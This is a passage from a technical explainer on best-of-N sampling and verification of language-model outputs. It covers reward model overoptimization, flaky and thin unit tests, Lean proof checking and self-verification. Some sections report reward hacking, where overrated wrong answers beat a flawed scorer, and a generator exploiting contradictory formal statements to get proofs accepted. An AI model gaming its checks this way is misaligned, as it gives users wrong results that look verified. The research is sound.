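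*UniScale* (2026), which describes a system for choosing between models and sampling methods, reports a similar pattern but interprets it more favourably. In 105,840 scored samples, its verifier's scores for wrong answers varied widely and were not consistently high. The paper attributes this to uncertainty and concludes that the scores are a stable signal for selection, with an AUROC of 0.81. That conclusion is reasonable for small pools, but in large ones the variation is a danger because some wrong answers may score above all the correct ones.

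### How opposite trends can average to a plateau

Average accuracy can stay level while accuracy is still rising on some problems and falling on the rest. Suppose that between 100 and 10,000 samples, a selector's accuracy rises from 60% to 90% on half of a benchmark's problems and falls from 30% to 1% on the other half. The average barely moves, from 45% to 45.5%. If accuracy on each problem tends to either 0% or 100%, the average levels off at the share of problems where it tends to 100%.

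This follows from the modal ceiling for voting but is an inference for best-of-N, although the results with the Skywork scorers show such opposite movements. It could also explain why ArmoRM's selections levelled off at about a hundred samples in Brown and colleagues' test, but the published averages don't show results for individual problems.

If accuracy had levelled off on every problem, extra samples would waste compute but not reduce accuracy. But if the average is flat because accuracy is rising on some problems and falling on others, stopping early on the ones where it is falling would improve overall accuracy.

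### How far selection can shift the output

A selector changes how often a system returns each answer. The usual measure of this change is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. It has a simple formula for best-of-N.

Let u be the share of the generator's possible candidates that score lower than the one returned. For a single random sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples, its density is N u^(N−1), because the other N−1 samples must all score lower. The KL divergence between the two distributions is

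ln N − (N−1)/N

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. This is exact if no two candidates tie and an upper bound if some do. It equals 1.4 nats for ten samples, 3.6 for a hundred and 8.2 for 10,000, so each tenfold increase in N eventually adds about 2.3 nats.

For comparison, an oracle verifier that returns only correct answers shifts the distribution by ln(1/p) nats, or 6.9 nats for a problem that the generator solves once in a thousand attempts. Best-of-N with 10,000 samples can shift it further. But the formula gives only the size of the shift, and an imperfect scorer may move much of the probability toward wrong answers.

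Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how true quality changes with this shift in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let one large reward model stand in for human judgment and trained smaller ones on its labels, so they could measure true quality without paying people to judge every answer. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score under best-of-N followed

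d(α − βd)

measured from the generator's own average. The constants α and β depend on the scorer. The true score rises while d is small, peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The score from the small reward model keeps rising throughout.

The decline is slow in terms of samples because d grows roughly as the square root of ln N. If the peak comes at about 150 samples, where d is 2, the curve returns to its starting level when d is 4, at around 24 million samples. The law describes an average quality score over many prompts, so it can't show whether a few prompts got much worse or all of them got slightly worse.

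### What a scorer's average error can guarantee

A developer can estimate a scorer's average error from labelled samples. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* how much accuracy can be guaranteed from this average alone. They define ε² as the mean squared difference between the scorer's output and the true reward over the generator's own samples.

Their analysis also uses a quantity called coverage, which compares the generator with a better source of answers and is different from the share of problems with a correct sample. It divides the better source's probability of each answer by the generator's, then averages these ratios over the better source's answers. If the better source returns only the generator's correct answers, in their original proportions, coverage equals 1/p, where p is the generator's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. A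 problem that the generator solves once in a thousand attempts has a coverage of 1,000, so higher values are worse.

Write C for this quantity and suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall of best-of-N compared with the better source, which they call regret, is at most a constant multiple of

C ln(1/ε)/N + √(Nε²)

provided N is large enough compared with C. The first term falls with N because good answers become more likely to appear. The second rises because rare errors do too.

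The second term comes from the worst case, in which all of the scorer's error falls on answers so rare that one turns up about once in N samples. If the average squared error is ε², the scorer must then be wrong by √(Nε²) on each of these answers. The paper proves that best-of-N does this badly in some cases, up to logarithmic factors.

For right-or-wrong rewards, the first term improves to exp(−N/C), and the recommended number of samples is about C ln(1/ε). If scorer A from the earlier example gives wrong candidates scores near 0 and correct ones scores near 1, its error is about 0.0007, because it is badly wrong on 0.07% of candidates. C is 1/0.3, or 3.3. Ignoring constant factors, the recommended number is 12 samples, which gives 98% accuracy. The true optimum is 17 samples, which gives 98.6%.

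With a well-chosen N, best-of-N is close to the best that any method can guarantee on problems with right and wrong answers. But N is hard to choose because C depends on the model's success rate on the problem, which is unknown when the problem hasn't been solved yet.

The paper proposes inference-time pessimism, a selection method whose performance stays above a guaranteed level however large N becomes. It calculates a threshold from a first set of scores, then accepts each new candidate with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. Best-of-N can return a rare candidate up to N times as often as the generator writes it. The pessimistic method caps this factor at a value that doesn't grow with N, so it still seldom returns a rare, overrated answer.

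Huang and colleagues compared the two methods with up to 8,192 samples from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single attempt.

| Scorer | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
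| ArmoRM | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

The smallest scorer, OASST, made best-of-N worse than a single attempt on GSM8K, and the pessimistic method prevented this. Otherwise, the choice of scorer mattered much more than the choice of method. Most differences between best-of-N and the pessimistic method were within the margin of error, and the pessimistic method had the advantage of a setting tuned for each case. The researchers expect it to help more on tasks such as grading whole proofs, where the reward is not simply right or wrong.

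### Can results with few samples predict results with many?

The average error doesn't show whether a scorer's mistakes are among its highest scores. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuller description, the ROC curve. Each cut-off score gives one point on the curve, with the share of wrong candidates accepted on the horizontal axis and the share of correct candidates accepted on the vertical axis. The strictest cut-offs are near the origin, and the most lenient are at the top right.

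They prove that for a single problem, only two things determine the accuracy of best-of-N: the generator's success rate p and the ROC curve. The same holds for rejection sampling, which draws candidates one at a time and returns the first to pass a cut-off. If the cut-off accepts a share T of the correct candidates and a share F of the wrong ones, the accuracy of rejection sampling is

Tp / (Tp + F(1−p))

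and it needs 1/(Tp + F(1−p)) samples on average. A stricter cut-off takes more samples, because fewer candidates pass. Dorner and colleagues show that rejection sampling is more accurate than best-of-N for the same average number of samples, but that both tend to the same limit. Developers seldom use it to select answers, partly because it's hard to run in parallel and the number of samples isn't fixed in advance.

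The limit depends on the slope of the curve at the origin, which measures how much more likely a correct candidate is than a wrong one to receive a top score. With slope s, accuracy tends to sp/(sp + 1 − p). At p = 0.3, a slope of 10 gives a limit of 81% and a slope of 100 gives 98%. If some correct candidates outscore every wrong one, as with scorer B, accuracy reaches 100%.

A finite slope above zero means that accuracy on a single problem levels off somewhere between 0% and 100%. If scores are normally distributed, this happens only when correct and wrong candidates have identical score distributions, because otherwise the slope is zero or infinite. Accuracy on a benchmark could therefore plateau because accuracy on each problem does, rather than because gains on some problems cancel out losses on others. Telling the two cases apart requires accuracy curves for individual problems.

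The start of the accuracy curve depends on the opposite corner of the ROC curve, where the cut-off rejects only the worst candidates. We can infer almost nothing about one corner from the shape of the other. Dorner and colleagues prove that even if we know the exact accuracy of rejection sampling up to some budget below the maximum, the data always fit both a scorer whose accuracy tends to 0% and one whose accuracy tends to 100%.

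If a higher score never means a candidate is less likely to be correct, accuracy can't fall as the budget grows. But knowing this doesn't help much in predicting how far accuracy will rise. As long as accuracy is still rising at the last measurement, the data fit both no further improvement and eventual perfect accuracy. In one test on a single GSM8K question, different verifiers gave similar accuracy with few samples and then diverged. Tests on all of GSM8K and MATH500, using Qwen3 and Llama models as verifiers, supported the same conclusion.

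*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) combines the two approaches. It uses the ROC curve and a measure of the generator's coverage to calculate how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one. This analysis is more exact, but it still requires knowing the curve.

Prediction requires an assumption about the unmeasured part of the curve. Yano and colleagues tested an early-stopping rule that makes such a prediction without correctness labels. After at least 32 samples, it fits two normal distributions to the scores, treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct candidates, and stops once the number of samples passes the estimated crossover. With the smallest Skywork scorer and a budget of 8,192 samples, the rule cut the number of samples by 28% and left overall accuracy unchanged at 37.3%. On the reward-hacking problems, it raised accuracy from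 3.7% to 7.9%. Stopping at 32 samples would have given 15.8% on those problems, so the rule usually stopped too late or not at all.

Measuring the top of the curve directly takes a lot of labelled data. If one wrong candidate in 10,000 outscores every correct one, a tester needs about 30,000 labelled wrong candidates for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such mistake. The rate of such mistakes also differs between problems, so pooling candidates from a whole benchmark can hide the problems where they are common.

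## Do unit tests and proof checkers remove the problem?

Software can run a program against tests or check a formal proof step by step, so the system doesn't need a learned scorer to pick the right candidate. A proof checker almost eliminates false positives, while unit tests, which compare a program's output on chosen inputs with the expected output, only make them rarer. Often the tests that would identify a correct program don't exist yet when the system has to choose.

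### 250 attempts at each GitHub issue

In 2024, Brown and colleagues had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an openly available coding model, attempt each of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite 250 times. It solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%.

The 56% is coverage, and the benchmark identified the working changes with its own tests, which are tied to a known fix. Someone with an unsolved issue would have 250 proposed changes and perhaps the project's existing tests, which can't confirm that a change fixes the new fault. A random choice among the 250 would be right 15.9% of the time. The existing tests might improve on that, but the experiment didn't measure by how much.

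The same caveat applies to the paper's cost comparison. Five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80, while single attempts by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and single attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The DeepSeek figure holds only if something can pick the right change out of the five, whereas single attempts need no selection.

Some programming tasks come with a good check. If a developer wants to speed up an existing program or translate it into another programming language, the original program supplies the expected output for any input.

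### When the tests are wrong

Brown and colleagues found that 34 of the 300 issues (11.3%) had flaky test suites, which gave different results on the same code from one run to the next. In 30 of these cases, the benchmark's own solution sometimes failed the tests. Two of the benchmark's issues involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. A code change that doesn't sort the elements passes only when they happen to come out in the order the test requires.

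Flaky tests are a particular problem for repeated sampling because each attempt is another chance for wrong code to pass by luck. If all 250 attempts at an issue are wrong but each has a 10% chance of passing the tests, at least one will almost certainly pass. Brown and colleagues ran the test suite 11 times on the 34 issues with flaky tests and took the majority verdict. In this example, that would cut the chance of at least one wrong attempt passing to about 7%. The overall trend was the same when they left those issues out.

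CodeContests has the opposite fault, in that some of its test suites reject correct programs. It lists correct Python solutions for 122 of its test problems, and on 35 of these (29%) the suite rejects at least one listed solution. Some suites accept only one of several valid outputs. Others contain inputs automatically generated by altering existing ones, and some of these break the problem's rules, for example by supplying a zero where the problem specifies a positive number. Correct programs can give different outputs on such an input. To pass, a generator must write a correct program that also happens to give the output the suite expects, so part of the rise in coverage on these problems is luck.

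Programs that compare final answers also reject correct work. Brown and colleagues graded GSM8K with software that reads the answer after four hash signs, so it can miss a correct number elsewhere in the response. A language model used as a checker handles unusual formats and notation better, but it can accept a wrong solution.

False positives are usually the more harmful of the two errors, and the damage they do depends on how rare correct candidates are.

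### How often is an accepted candidate correct?

The formula that Dorner and colleagues use for rejection sampling, which returns the first candidate to pass, also gives the precision of a check. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct on a given problem, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of correct candidates that the check accepts, and FPR its false positive rate. The precision is then

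p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1−p)·FPR)

If a model generates 10,000 candidates for a problem with p = 1%, about 100 are correct. A check with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 2% accepts about 95 of the correct candidates and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 32% of accepted candidates are correct. With an FPR of 0.1%, it accepts about ten wrong candidates, and its precision is 91%. The table shows the precision for other values of p, with the TPR still at 95%.

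| False positive rate | p = 50% | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 84% | 32% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The formula doesn't include the number of retries because each attempt is independent of the ones before it. The first candidate to pass is therefore as likely to be correct on the third attempt as on the three-hundredth. More retries only raise the chance that some candidate passes. At p = 1%, the system needs an average of 34 samples to get a candidate past the weaker check and 95 to get one past the stricter check.

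The right-hand columns matter most for repeated sampling. A generator with p = 50% rarely needs more than a few attempts. The problems that become solvable with a thousand samples are mostly those with p around 0.1%. On those problems, even if a check rejects 98% of wrong candidates, about 95% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

### Weak models and thin test suites

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python tasks that each have an extended version with many more tests. The researchers used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to decide whether an accepted program was correct. They collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and at least 50 per MBPP task from each model. The models, which ranged from early code generators to GPT-4o, are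 all now old.

One task is to return the positive numbers in a list. The early model CodeGen wrote a program that also converted each one to a whole number, turning 2.5 into 2. The program passed because the original tests contain only whole numbers. Another task is to return the difference between the first even and the first odd number in a list. GPT-3.5 returned the absolute difference, which is wrong whenever the true difference is negative.

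Stroebl and colleagues found that the less accurate a model was with one attempt, the larger the share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. The relationship was nearly linear across model families. They speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs. That may be true, but the precision formula predicts a similar pattern even without that difference. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. If 80% of a model's programs are correct, 94% of those that pass are correct. If 40% are correct, only 73% of those that pass are, even though the tests catch the same share of wrong programs in both cases.

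The main conclusion holds whichever explanation is right. A system that returns the first program to pass cannot be more accurate than the programs that pass. If that accuracy is lower than a stronger model's accuracy with one attempt, the weaker model cannot catch up however many samples it draws. Many of the weaker models could not catch up with GPT-4o for this reason. The exact limits are uncertain because some models never passed the tests on some tasks. Command Light, a small model from Cohere, had no passing program for a substantial share of the HumanEval tasks after a thousand attempts.

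This seems to contradict Brown and colleagues' finding that weaker models overtake a single attempt by GPT-4o, but the two studies graded programs differently. Brown and colleagues used the same tests to select a program and to grade it, so a wrong program that passed counted as a success. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed the false positives in their own study if they had used the original tests for both.

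The ceiling comes from the test suite, whose faults were concentrated in some of the tasks. The original tests had a precision below 90% on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks analyzed and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks. The extended tests also had faults. The researchers dropped 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. These failures occurred mainly because the function that compared outputs crashed on large numbers.

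### How many attempts are worth making?

Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts a system should make before stopping. They gave one point for returning a correct program and none for returning nothing, and subtracted between 0 and 8 points for returning a wrong program that had passed the tests. With a 4-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. They conclude that the best limit is often below ten even if computing power is free.

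The optimal number of attempts is finite because the tasks differ in difficulty. A system solves most of the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where a larger share of the programs that pass the tests are wrong.

The optimum depends heavily on the assumed penalty for a wrong answer. The paper's appendix describes a simplified model with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.87 on 58% of the tasks and 0.13 on the other 42%. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. These values give the following optimum for each penalty.

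| Cost of a wrong program, relative to the benefit of a correct one | Best number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.6 | No limit |
| 0.7 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 | 1 |
| Above about 5 | 0 |

The threshold of 0.6 comes from the precision on the hard tasks. If a wrong program does V times as much harm as a correct one does good, accepting a program is worthwhile only when the precision is above V/(1+V), which is 50% for V = 1 and 80% for V = 4. On the hard tasks, the precision is 0.13/(0.13 + 0.87 × 0.25), or 37%, so further attempts are worthwhile only when V is below about 0.6.

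An ordinary benchmark scores a wrong answer the same as no answer, so the penalty for a wrong answer is zero and extra attempts can never lower the expected score. The penalty is fairly low for a programmer who reads every proposed change before using it, and is mostly wasted time. For code that runs unread in a security-sensitive system, it could be far above 5. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence about which penalty applies in any real deployment. They also found that, at low penalties, the optimal number of attempts was much higher for Code Llama than for Llama-3.1-70B, and could not explain why.

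The best number of attempts is just as sensitive to the quality of the tests. If the suite accepted 2.5% of wrong programs instead of 25%, precision on the hard tasks would rise from 37% to 86%, and further attempts would be worthwhile as long as the penalty for a wrong program was less than about 6 times the benefit of a correct one. At a penalty of 4 times the benefit, the best policy would change from one attempt to unlimited attempts. Real benchmarks also contain tasks that a model almost never solves, and better tests would help less on those.

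The result is therefore a strong argument against sampling from a weak model and checking its programs with too few tests. It is a much weaker argument against repeated sampling in general, because developers can improve the tests and use more information than whether a program passes. Stroebl and colleagues considered systems that return the first program to pass, but a system could collect many passing programs and compare how they behave on further inputs. They also found that false positives broke requested style rules, such as naming conventions, more often than correct programs did, so code style may help identify them.

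### Tests written by a language model

Few users will write hundreds of tests for each task, but a language model can. The benefit depends on whether the new tests catch different mistakes from the old ones. At p = 1%, a check with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 2% has a precision of 32%. If a second check of the same quality makes independent errors, 96% of the programs that pass both are correct. If the second check accepts the same wrong programs as the first, the precision stays at 32%.

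He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, studied what happens when the generator and the tests rely on the same false assumption. They added a false statement to the description of a programming task, for example that the input list is already sorted, but left the hidden tests unchanged. The generator wrote 64 programs from this description. A language model wrote tests from the same description, and the system returned the program that passed the largest share of these tests. The table shows results in percent for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with and without the false statement.

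| Benchmark and model size | Description | One sample | Selected from 64 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, 7 billion | Original | 78.0 | 82.1 | 94.5 |
| | False statement | 70.4 | 77.0 | 89.9 |
| HumanEval+, 32 billion | Original | 83.7 | 85.8 | 90.5 |
| | False statement | 69.4 | 72.0 | 84.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, 7 billion | Original | 52.1 | 75.7 | 88.5 |
| | False statement | 47.0 | 71.3 | 86.0 |
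| LiveCodeBench, 32 billion | Original | 74.5 | 86.4 | 91.2 |
| | False statement | 66.6 | 80.3 | 88.4 |

Even with the original descriptions, model-written tests left a selection gap of between 4 and 21 percentage points across the 11 combinations of model and benchmark. They were more useful on LiveCodeBench, where they closed about two-thirds of the distance between a single sample and coverage, than on HumanEval+, where they closed between a quarter and a third for the models in the table. (The LiveCodeBench problems were probably easier than those that Venkatkrishna and colleagues used, on which the same 7-billion-parameter model was right only 16% of the time.)

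The false statement lowered selection accuracy in all 11 combinations, by 8.4 points overall. This was partly because the generator wrote fewer correct programs, but the selection gap also widened in every combination, by 4.3 points overall. The widening was statistically significant in only four individual combinations.

The tests became worse because the false statement also influenced the model that wrote them. When the description said that lists were sorted, unsorted lists appeared in 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's list tests on HumanEval+, down from 41%. A true but irrelevant statement had almost no effect. In one task, the selected program assumed that every number after the first even one in a list was also even. None of the tests contained a list that would expose the error, so the program outscored a correct one in the same pool.

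To separate the effect of the tests from that of the programs, He and colleagues kept the same 64 programs per task and removed the false statement only from the description given to the model that wrote the tests. The selection gap shrank by 3 to 8 points, depending on the model.

More tests from the same source barely helped, whether or not the description contained the false statement. With the false statement, raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 did not change the 7-billion-parameter model's selection gap on HumanEval+ and reduced it by 2.6 points on MBPP. With the original descriptions, the gap fell by less than half a point on both benchmarks.

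On HumanEval+ with the false statement, a separate audit that judged each program's robustness without relying on that statement raised the smaller model's selection accuracy by up to 5.4 points, from 77.0% to 82.4%. Extra tests raised it by one point, and extra samples lowered it slightly. The audit's best result was about as accurate as the tests were with the original description, although the gain amounts to only eight tasks. He et al. also trained a simple classifier to predict, from the pattern of test results alone, when the system would pass over a correct program. It had an AUROC of 0.85, so a system could flag many of the suspect cases before returning an answer.

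The experiment doesn't show how often such mistakes occur in practice, because the researchers inserted the false statements themselves. But users sometimes misdescribe their data, and a model can also misread a correct description. A model that writes both the program and the tests may repeat its misreading in both.

### What if the check is weak or missing?

Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, varied the strength of the check. They used LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, solved in at least one of 512 attempts but in fewer than 70% of them. The weakest of their seven checks accepted every program. Three artificial checks rejected 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs, and the other three used the benchmark's public tests, its private tests, or both together. They mainly measured the share of accepted programs that were correct,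 out of eight submissions per problem.

For a problem with p = 30%, the precision formula gives 30% if the check accepts everything, and 36%, 46% and 63% for the three artificial checks if they accept every correct program. Even a check that rejects three-quarters of wrong programs leaves more than a third of the accepted ones wrong. In the experiment, larger pools improved rejection sampling mainly when the check was strong.

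Yoshiyama and colleagues also tested a way to choose among the programs that pass. The method runs them on the same inputs, groups those that give the same outputs, and returns a program from the largest group. It requires test inputs but not the expected outputs, so a user could apply it to a new problem. Its accuracy improved with more samples because agreement became more informative. But the modal ceiling still applied, so the method did well only when the correct group was the largest, and accuracy fell sharply when that group ranked second.

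Their own method is designed to raise p instead of improving the check. One copy of the model writes practice problems related to the target problem, each with a reference program that produces the expected outputs for the test inputs. A second copy attempts these problems, and reinforcement learning rewards it for passing their tests. The first copy gets the highest reward for problems that the second solves about half the time. After several rounds of training, which never use the target problem's own tests, the second copy attempts the target problem.

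With each of the seven checks, this method had the highest average accuracy, and that accuracy hardly depended on the check. With no check, it raised accuracy by 35 percentage points. But it made almost no difference on problems that the original model solved in 10% of its attempts or fewer. On those problems, it did slightly worse with the strongest checks than ordinary sampling, which could still find the rare correct program. Training can replace a check when the model already succeeds fairly often, but it doesn't help when successes are rare, which is when large pools are worth generating. It also has to be repeated for every new problem.

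### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the assumptions, the definitions and the rules of logic. Unless the checker has a bug, its false positive rate is zero, so the precision formula gives 100% for any p above zero. Even if only one of 10,000 attempts is a valid proof, the system can find it without a learned scorer or a vote.

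A proof checker can still reject a valid proof, usually because it runs out of time. Brown and colleagues allowed ten seconds for each proof step in their tests on MiniF2F. The generator can usually try again after a rejection. In principle, every valid proof it writes might exceed the time limit, but Stroebl and colleagues say it's unclear whether this happens in practice.

Unlike the tests in SWE-bench Lite, the checker needs only the statement of a theorem, not a previous solution. But its guarantee covers only that formal statement, which may differ from the original problem. One MiniF2F statement concerns the volume of a solid such as a cone. Given positive real numbers b, h and v with v = 1/3 · (b · h), b = 30 and h = 13/2, the task is to prove that v = 65, so the statement already contains the answer. Someone who wants to know the volume must first propose a number and then try to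 prove it, though a wrong number would give a statement with no proof.

Suppose the translator had declared b, h and v as natural numbers instead of real numbers. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 1/3 becomes 0 and the first equation becomes v = 0. This contradicts the assumption that v is positive. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so Lean would accept a proof that v = 65 and also a proof that v = 66. The checker would be working correctly, but neither proof would establish the cone's volume.

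People translated the MiniF2F statements by hand, yet Brown and colleagues still used a corrected version of the original set. They suggest that future systems could translate informal problems into Lean automatically, which would extend proof checking to far more of mathematics but would also reintroduce false positives. Suppose 95% of a model's translations are faithful, and 1% of its attempts to prove those succeed. Another 1% of its translations have contradictory assumptions, which it exploits in half of its attempts. If the system makes a new translation for each attempt and stops at the first proof that Lean accepts, about a third of the accepted proofs will be of faulty statements.

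A system can catch some of these errors by also trying to prove the opposite of the statement, since contradictory assumptions allow a proof of both. This check would miss a consistent statement of a different problem, such as one that leaves out the factor of 1/3 and asks for a proof that v = 195. Lean would accept a correct proof of that statement, and only a comparison with the original wording would reveal the mistake.

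## Can more computation spent on checking close the gap?

Most mathematics problems come without a formal statement, and most programming tasks come without a complete set of tests, so a language model often has to judge the candidate solutions. A single verdict from a model is unreliable, but a system can use more computation to get better ones. It can have the model reason in writing before deciding, repeat the judgement and average the results, or show the model several candidates at once. These methods all narrow the selection gap but don't close it. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) combined them on pools of 128 candidates in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, and selection accuracy was still an average of 14.3 percentage points below coverage.

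### Fifty written checks of each candidate

A generative verifier, unlike ArmoRM, writes out an analysis before giving a verdict, so it can redo a calculation or look for a missing case. In self-verification, the generator checks its own candidates this way, usually without further training.

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, tested self-verification with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model that is now far behind the best. The model wrote 200 solutions to each question and could check each solution 50 times. In each check, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, searched it for errors and gave a yes-or-no verdict. A solution's score was its share of yes verdicts. If the top three scores were within 5% of each other and the solutions disagreed on the answer, the model also compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair, and the system returned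 the solution that won the most comparisons.

The table shows the results in percent. The two LiveBench sets contain mathematics problems and logic puzzles.

| Benchmark | One sample | Majority voting | Self-verification | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 85.2 | 92.0 | 93.4 | 99.0 |
| LiveBench Math | 52.0 | 59.0 | 67.5 | 82.0 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 45.0 | 53.6 | 69.3 | 97.9 |
| AIME 2024, second exam | 6.7 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 73.3 |

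Self-verification beat voting on all four, and closed 20% to 57% of the gap between voting and coverage. Each figure comes from a single run, and the AIME exam has only 15 questions, so the rise from 26.7% to 53.3% represents four more correct answers. Lucky guesses also inflate some of the coverage figures. One type of LiveBench puzzle asks for three yes-or-no answers, which have only eight possible combinations, and 200 samples covered every puzzle of that type.

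One AIME question shows why repeating the check matters. Only one of the 200 solutions reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1. The correct solution passed 98% of its checks. The next-highest pass rate was 76%, for the wrong answer 6, which 11 solutions reached. If every solution passed at the rate listed for its answer, checking each one once would accept about 75 wrong solutions along with the correct one, and a random pick among them would almost certainly be wrong. Checking each solution 50 times is enough to distinguish a 98% pass rate from a 76% one.

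The pairwise comparisons mattered most on MATH500. Self-verification solved 467 of the 500 problems with them and 457 without them, which is slightly fewer than the 460 solved by voting. The top three solutions had an average score of nearly 90%, so the individual checks could hardly separate them. Rewriting the solutions had a smaller effect. Without it, the false positive rate rose from 17% to 18% on a set of MATH solutions and from 7% to 12% on a small set of AIME solutions.

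Zhao and colleagues also report that the verifier got better as the pool grew, even on questions where the pool already contained a correct solution. They call this implicit scaling and suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is well argued and therefore easy to verify. This may be right, but the trend covers at most 200 samples, and Cobbe and colleagues' verifier did not peak until 400.

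### Showing the verifier several candidates at once

A model often misses an error when it reads only one solution. If it also sees a solution with a different answer, it can look for the error where the two diverge.

Buvanesh and colleagues give an example from HMMT that asks for the smallest possible value of xyz, where x, y and z are positive numbers satisfying three equations involving logarithms. The equations have two solutions, with products of 576 and 1/576, so the answer is 1/576. A generator that assumes all three numbers are above 1 finds only 576. Of 128 candidates, 67 made that mistake and 45 were correct, so majority voting failed.

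The researchers had the model rate one of the wrong solutions 20 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The model gave the solution a 10 in 19 of the 20 ratings when it was shown alone, but a 1 or a 2 in 17 ratings when it was shown in random groups of four. In one of those groups, a single candidate had the answer 1/576, and the verifier then identified that the problem only required the numbers to be positive.

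There are 8,128 possible pairs of 128 candidates, so comparing all of them is expensive. Researchers have proposed several ways to choose which comparisons to make:

- V1, from Singh and colleagues (2026), runs a tournament in which candidates with similar scores meet each other.
- The Probabilistic Pivot Tournament, from Kwok and colleagues (2026), first makes sure that every candidate takes part in a comparison, then holds a tournament.
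- SCORPIO, the method that Buvanesh and colleagues propose, divides the candidates into random groups of four and has the model rate all four together. It then reshuffles the groups, repeats the process and averages each candidate's ratings.

One round of SCORPIO takes 32 model calls for 128 candidates, while rating each candidate alone takes 128. The calls are longer, but the same amount of computation still allows more ratings of each candidate.

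The main test used two openly available models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, each judging its own solutions. The problems came from the February 2025 HMMT contest, 131 recent LiveCodeBench tasks and 100 Reasoning Gym puzzles. On the contest problems and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points above that of the better alternative, either V1 or rating candidates one at a time. It matched that alternative's best accuracy at 17% to 41% lower total cost. On LiveCodeBench, all three methods reached about the same accuracy. In a separate test with GPT-OSS-20B, SCORPIO beat the Probabilistic Pivot Tournament by 8 points on HMMT and equalled it on LiveCodeBench for less money.

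These are useful gains, but coverage was still well ahead. The 14.3-point gap is an average over the two models and three benchmarks.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

To find out why more checking stopped helping, Buvanesh and colleagues measured the ranking error, which is the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong candidate in which the wrong one scores at least as high as the correct one. Because the model's ratings vary between runs, it may rank a pair correctly in some runs and wrongly in others.

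Let p be the probability that the scoring procedure ranks a particular pair wrongly. Let Z be 1 when this happens and 0 when it doesn't. The average of Z is p. Since Z is always 0 or 1, Z² equals Z, so the average of Z² is also p. The variance of Z is the average of its square minus the square of its average, or p − p², which equals p(1−p). The pair's error therefore splits into two parts:

p = p² + p(1−p)

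The first part, the squared bias, is large when the procedure ranks the pair wrongly nearly every time. The second, the variance, is large when the order keeps changing.

| Chance of a wrong order, p | Squared bias, p² | Variance, p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

Pairs with p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 have the same variance because the procedure ranks them equally consistently. At p = 0.5, the verifier is as likely to rank a pair correctly as incorrectly, yet half of the error counts as bias. The bias term is therefore a good measure of consistent misranking only when p is close to 1.

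Averaging more ratings pushes p towards 0 or 1, depending on which candidate has the higher average rating. Suppose the random variation in a single comparison is normally distributed, and the two averages differ by a quarter of its typical size. The chance of ranking the two candidates in the wrong order then changes as follows.

| Ratings averaged | Correct candidate rated higher on average | Wrong candidate rated higher on average |
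|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 20 | 13% | 87% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 99.4% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated ratings helps when a verifier is right more than half the time on a pair of solutions, and hurts when it is right less often. Zhao and colleagues saw both effects when they asked other models to pick the correct solution from pairs that Gemini had struggled with. Moving from one attempt to a majority vote of five lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 43% to 35% and raised that of OpenAI's o1-preview from 84.5% to 92%. Both models are old, but the same arithmetic applies to any verifier.

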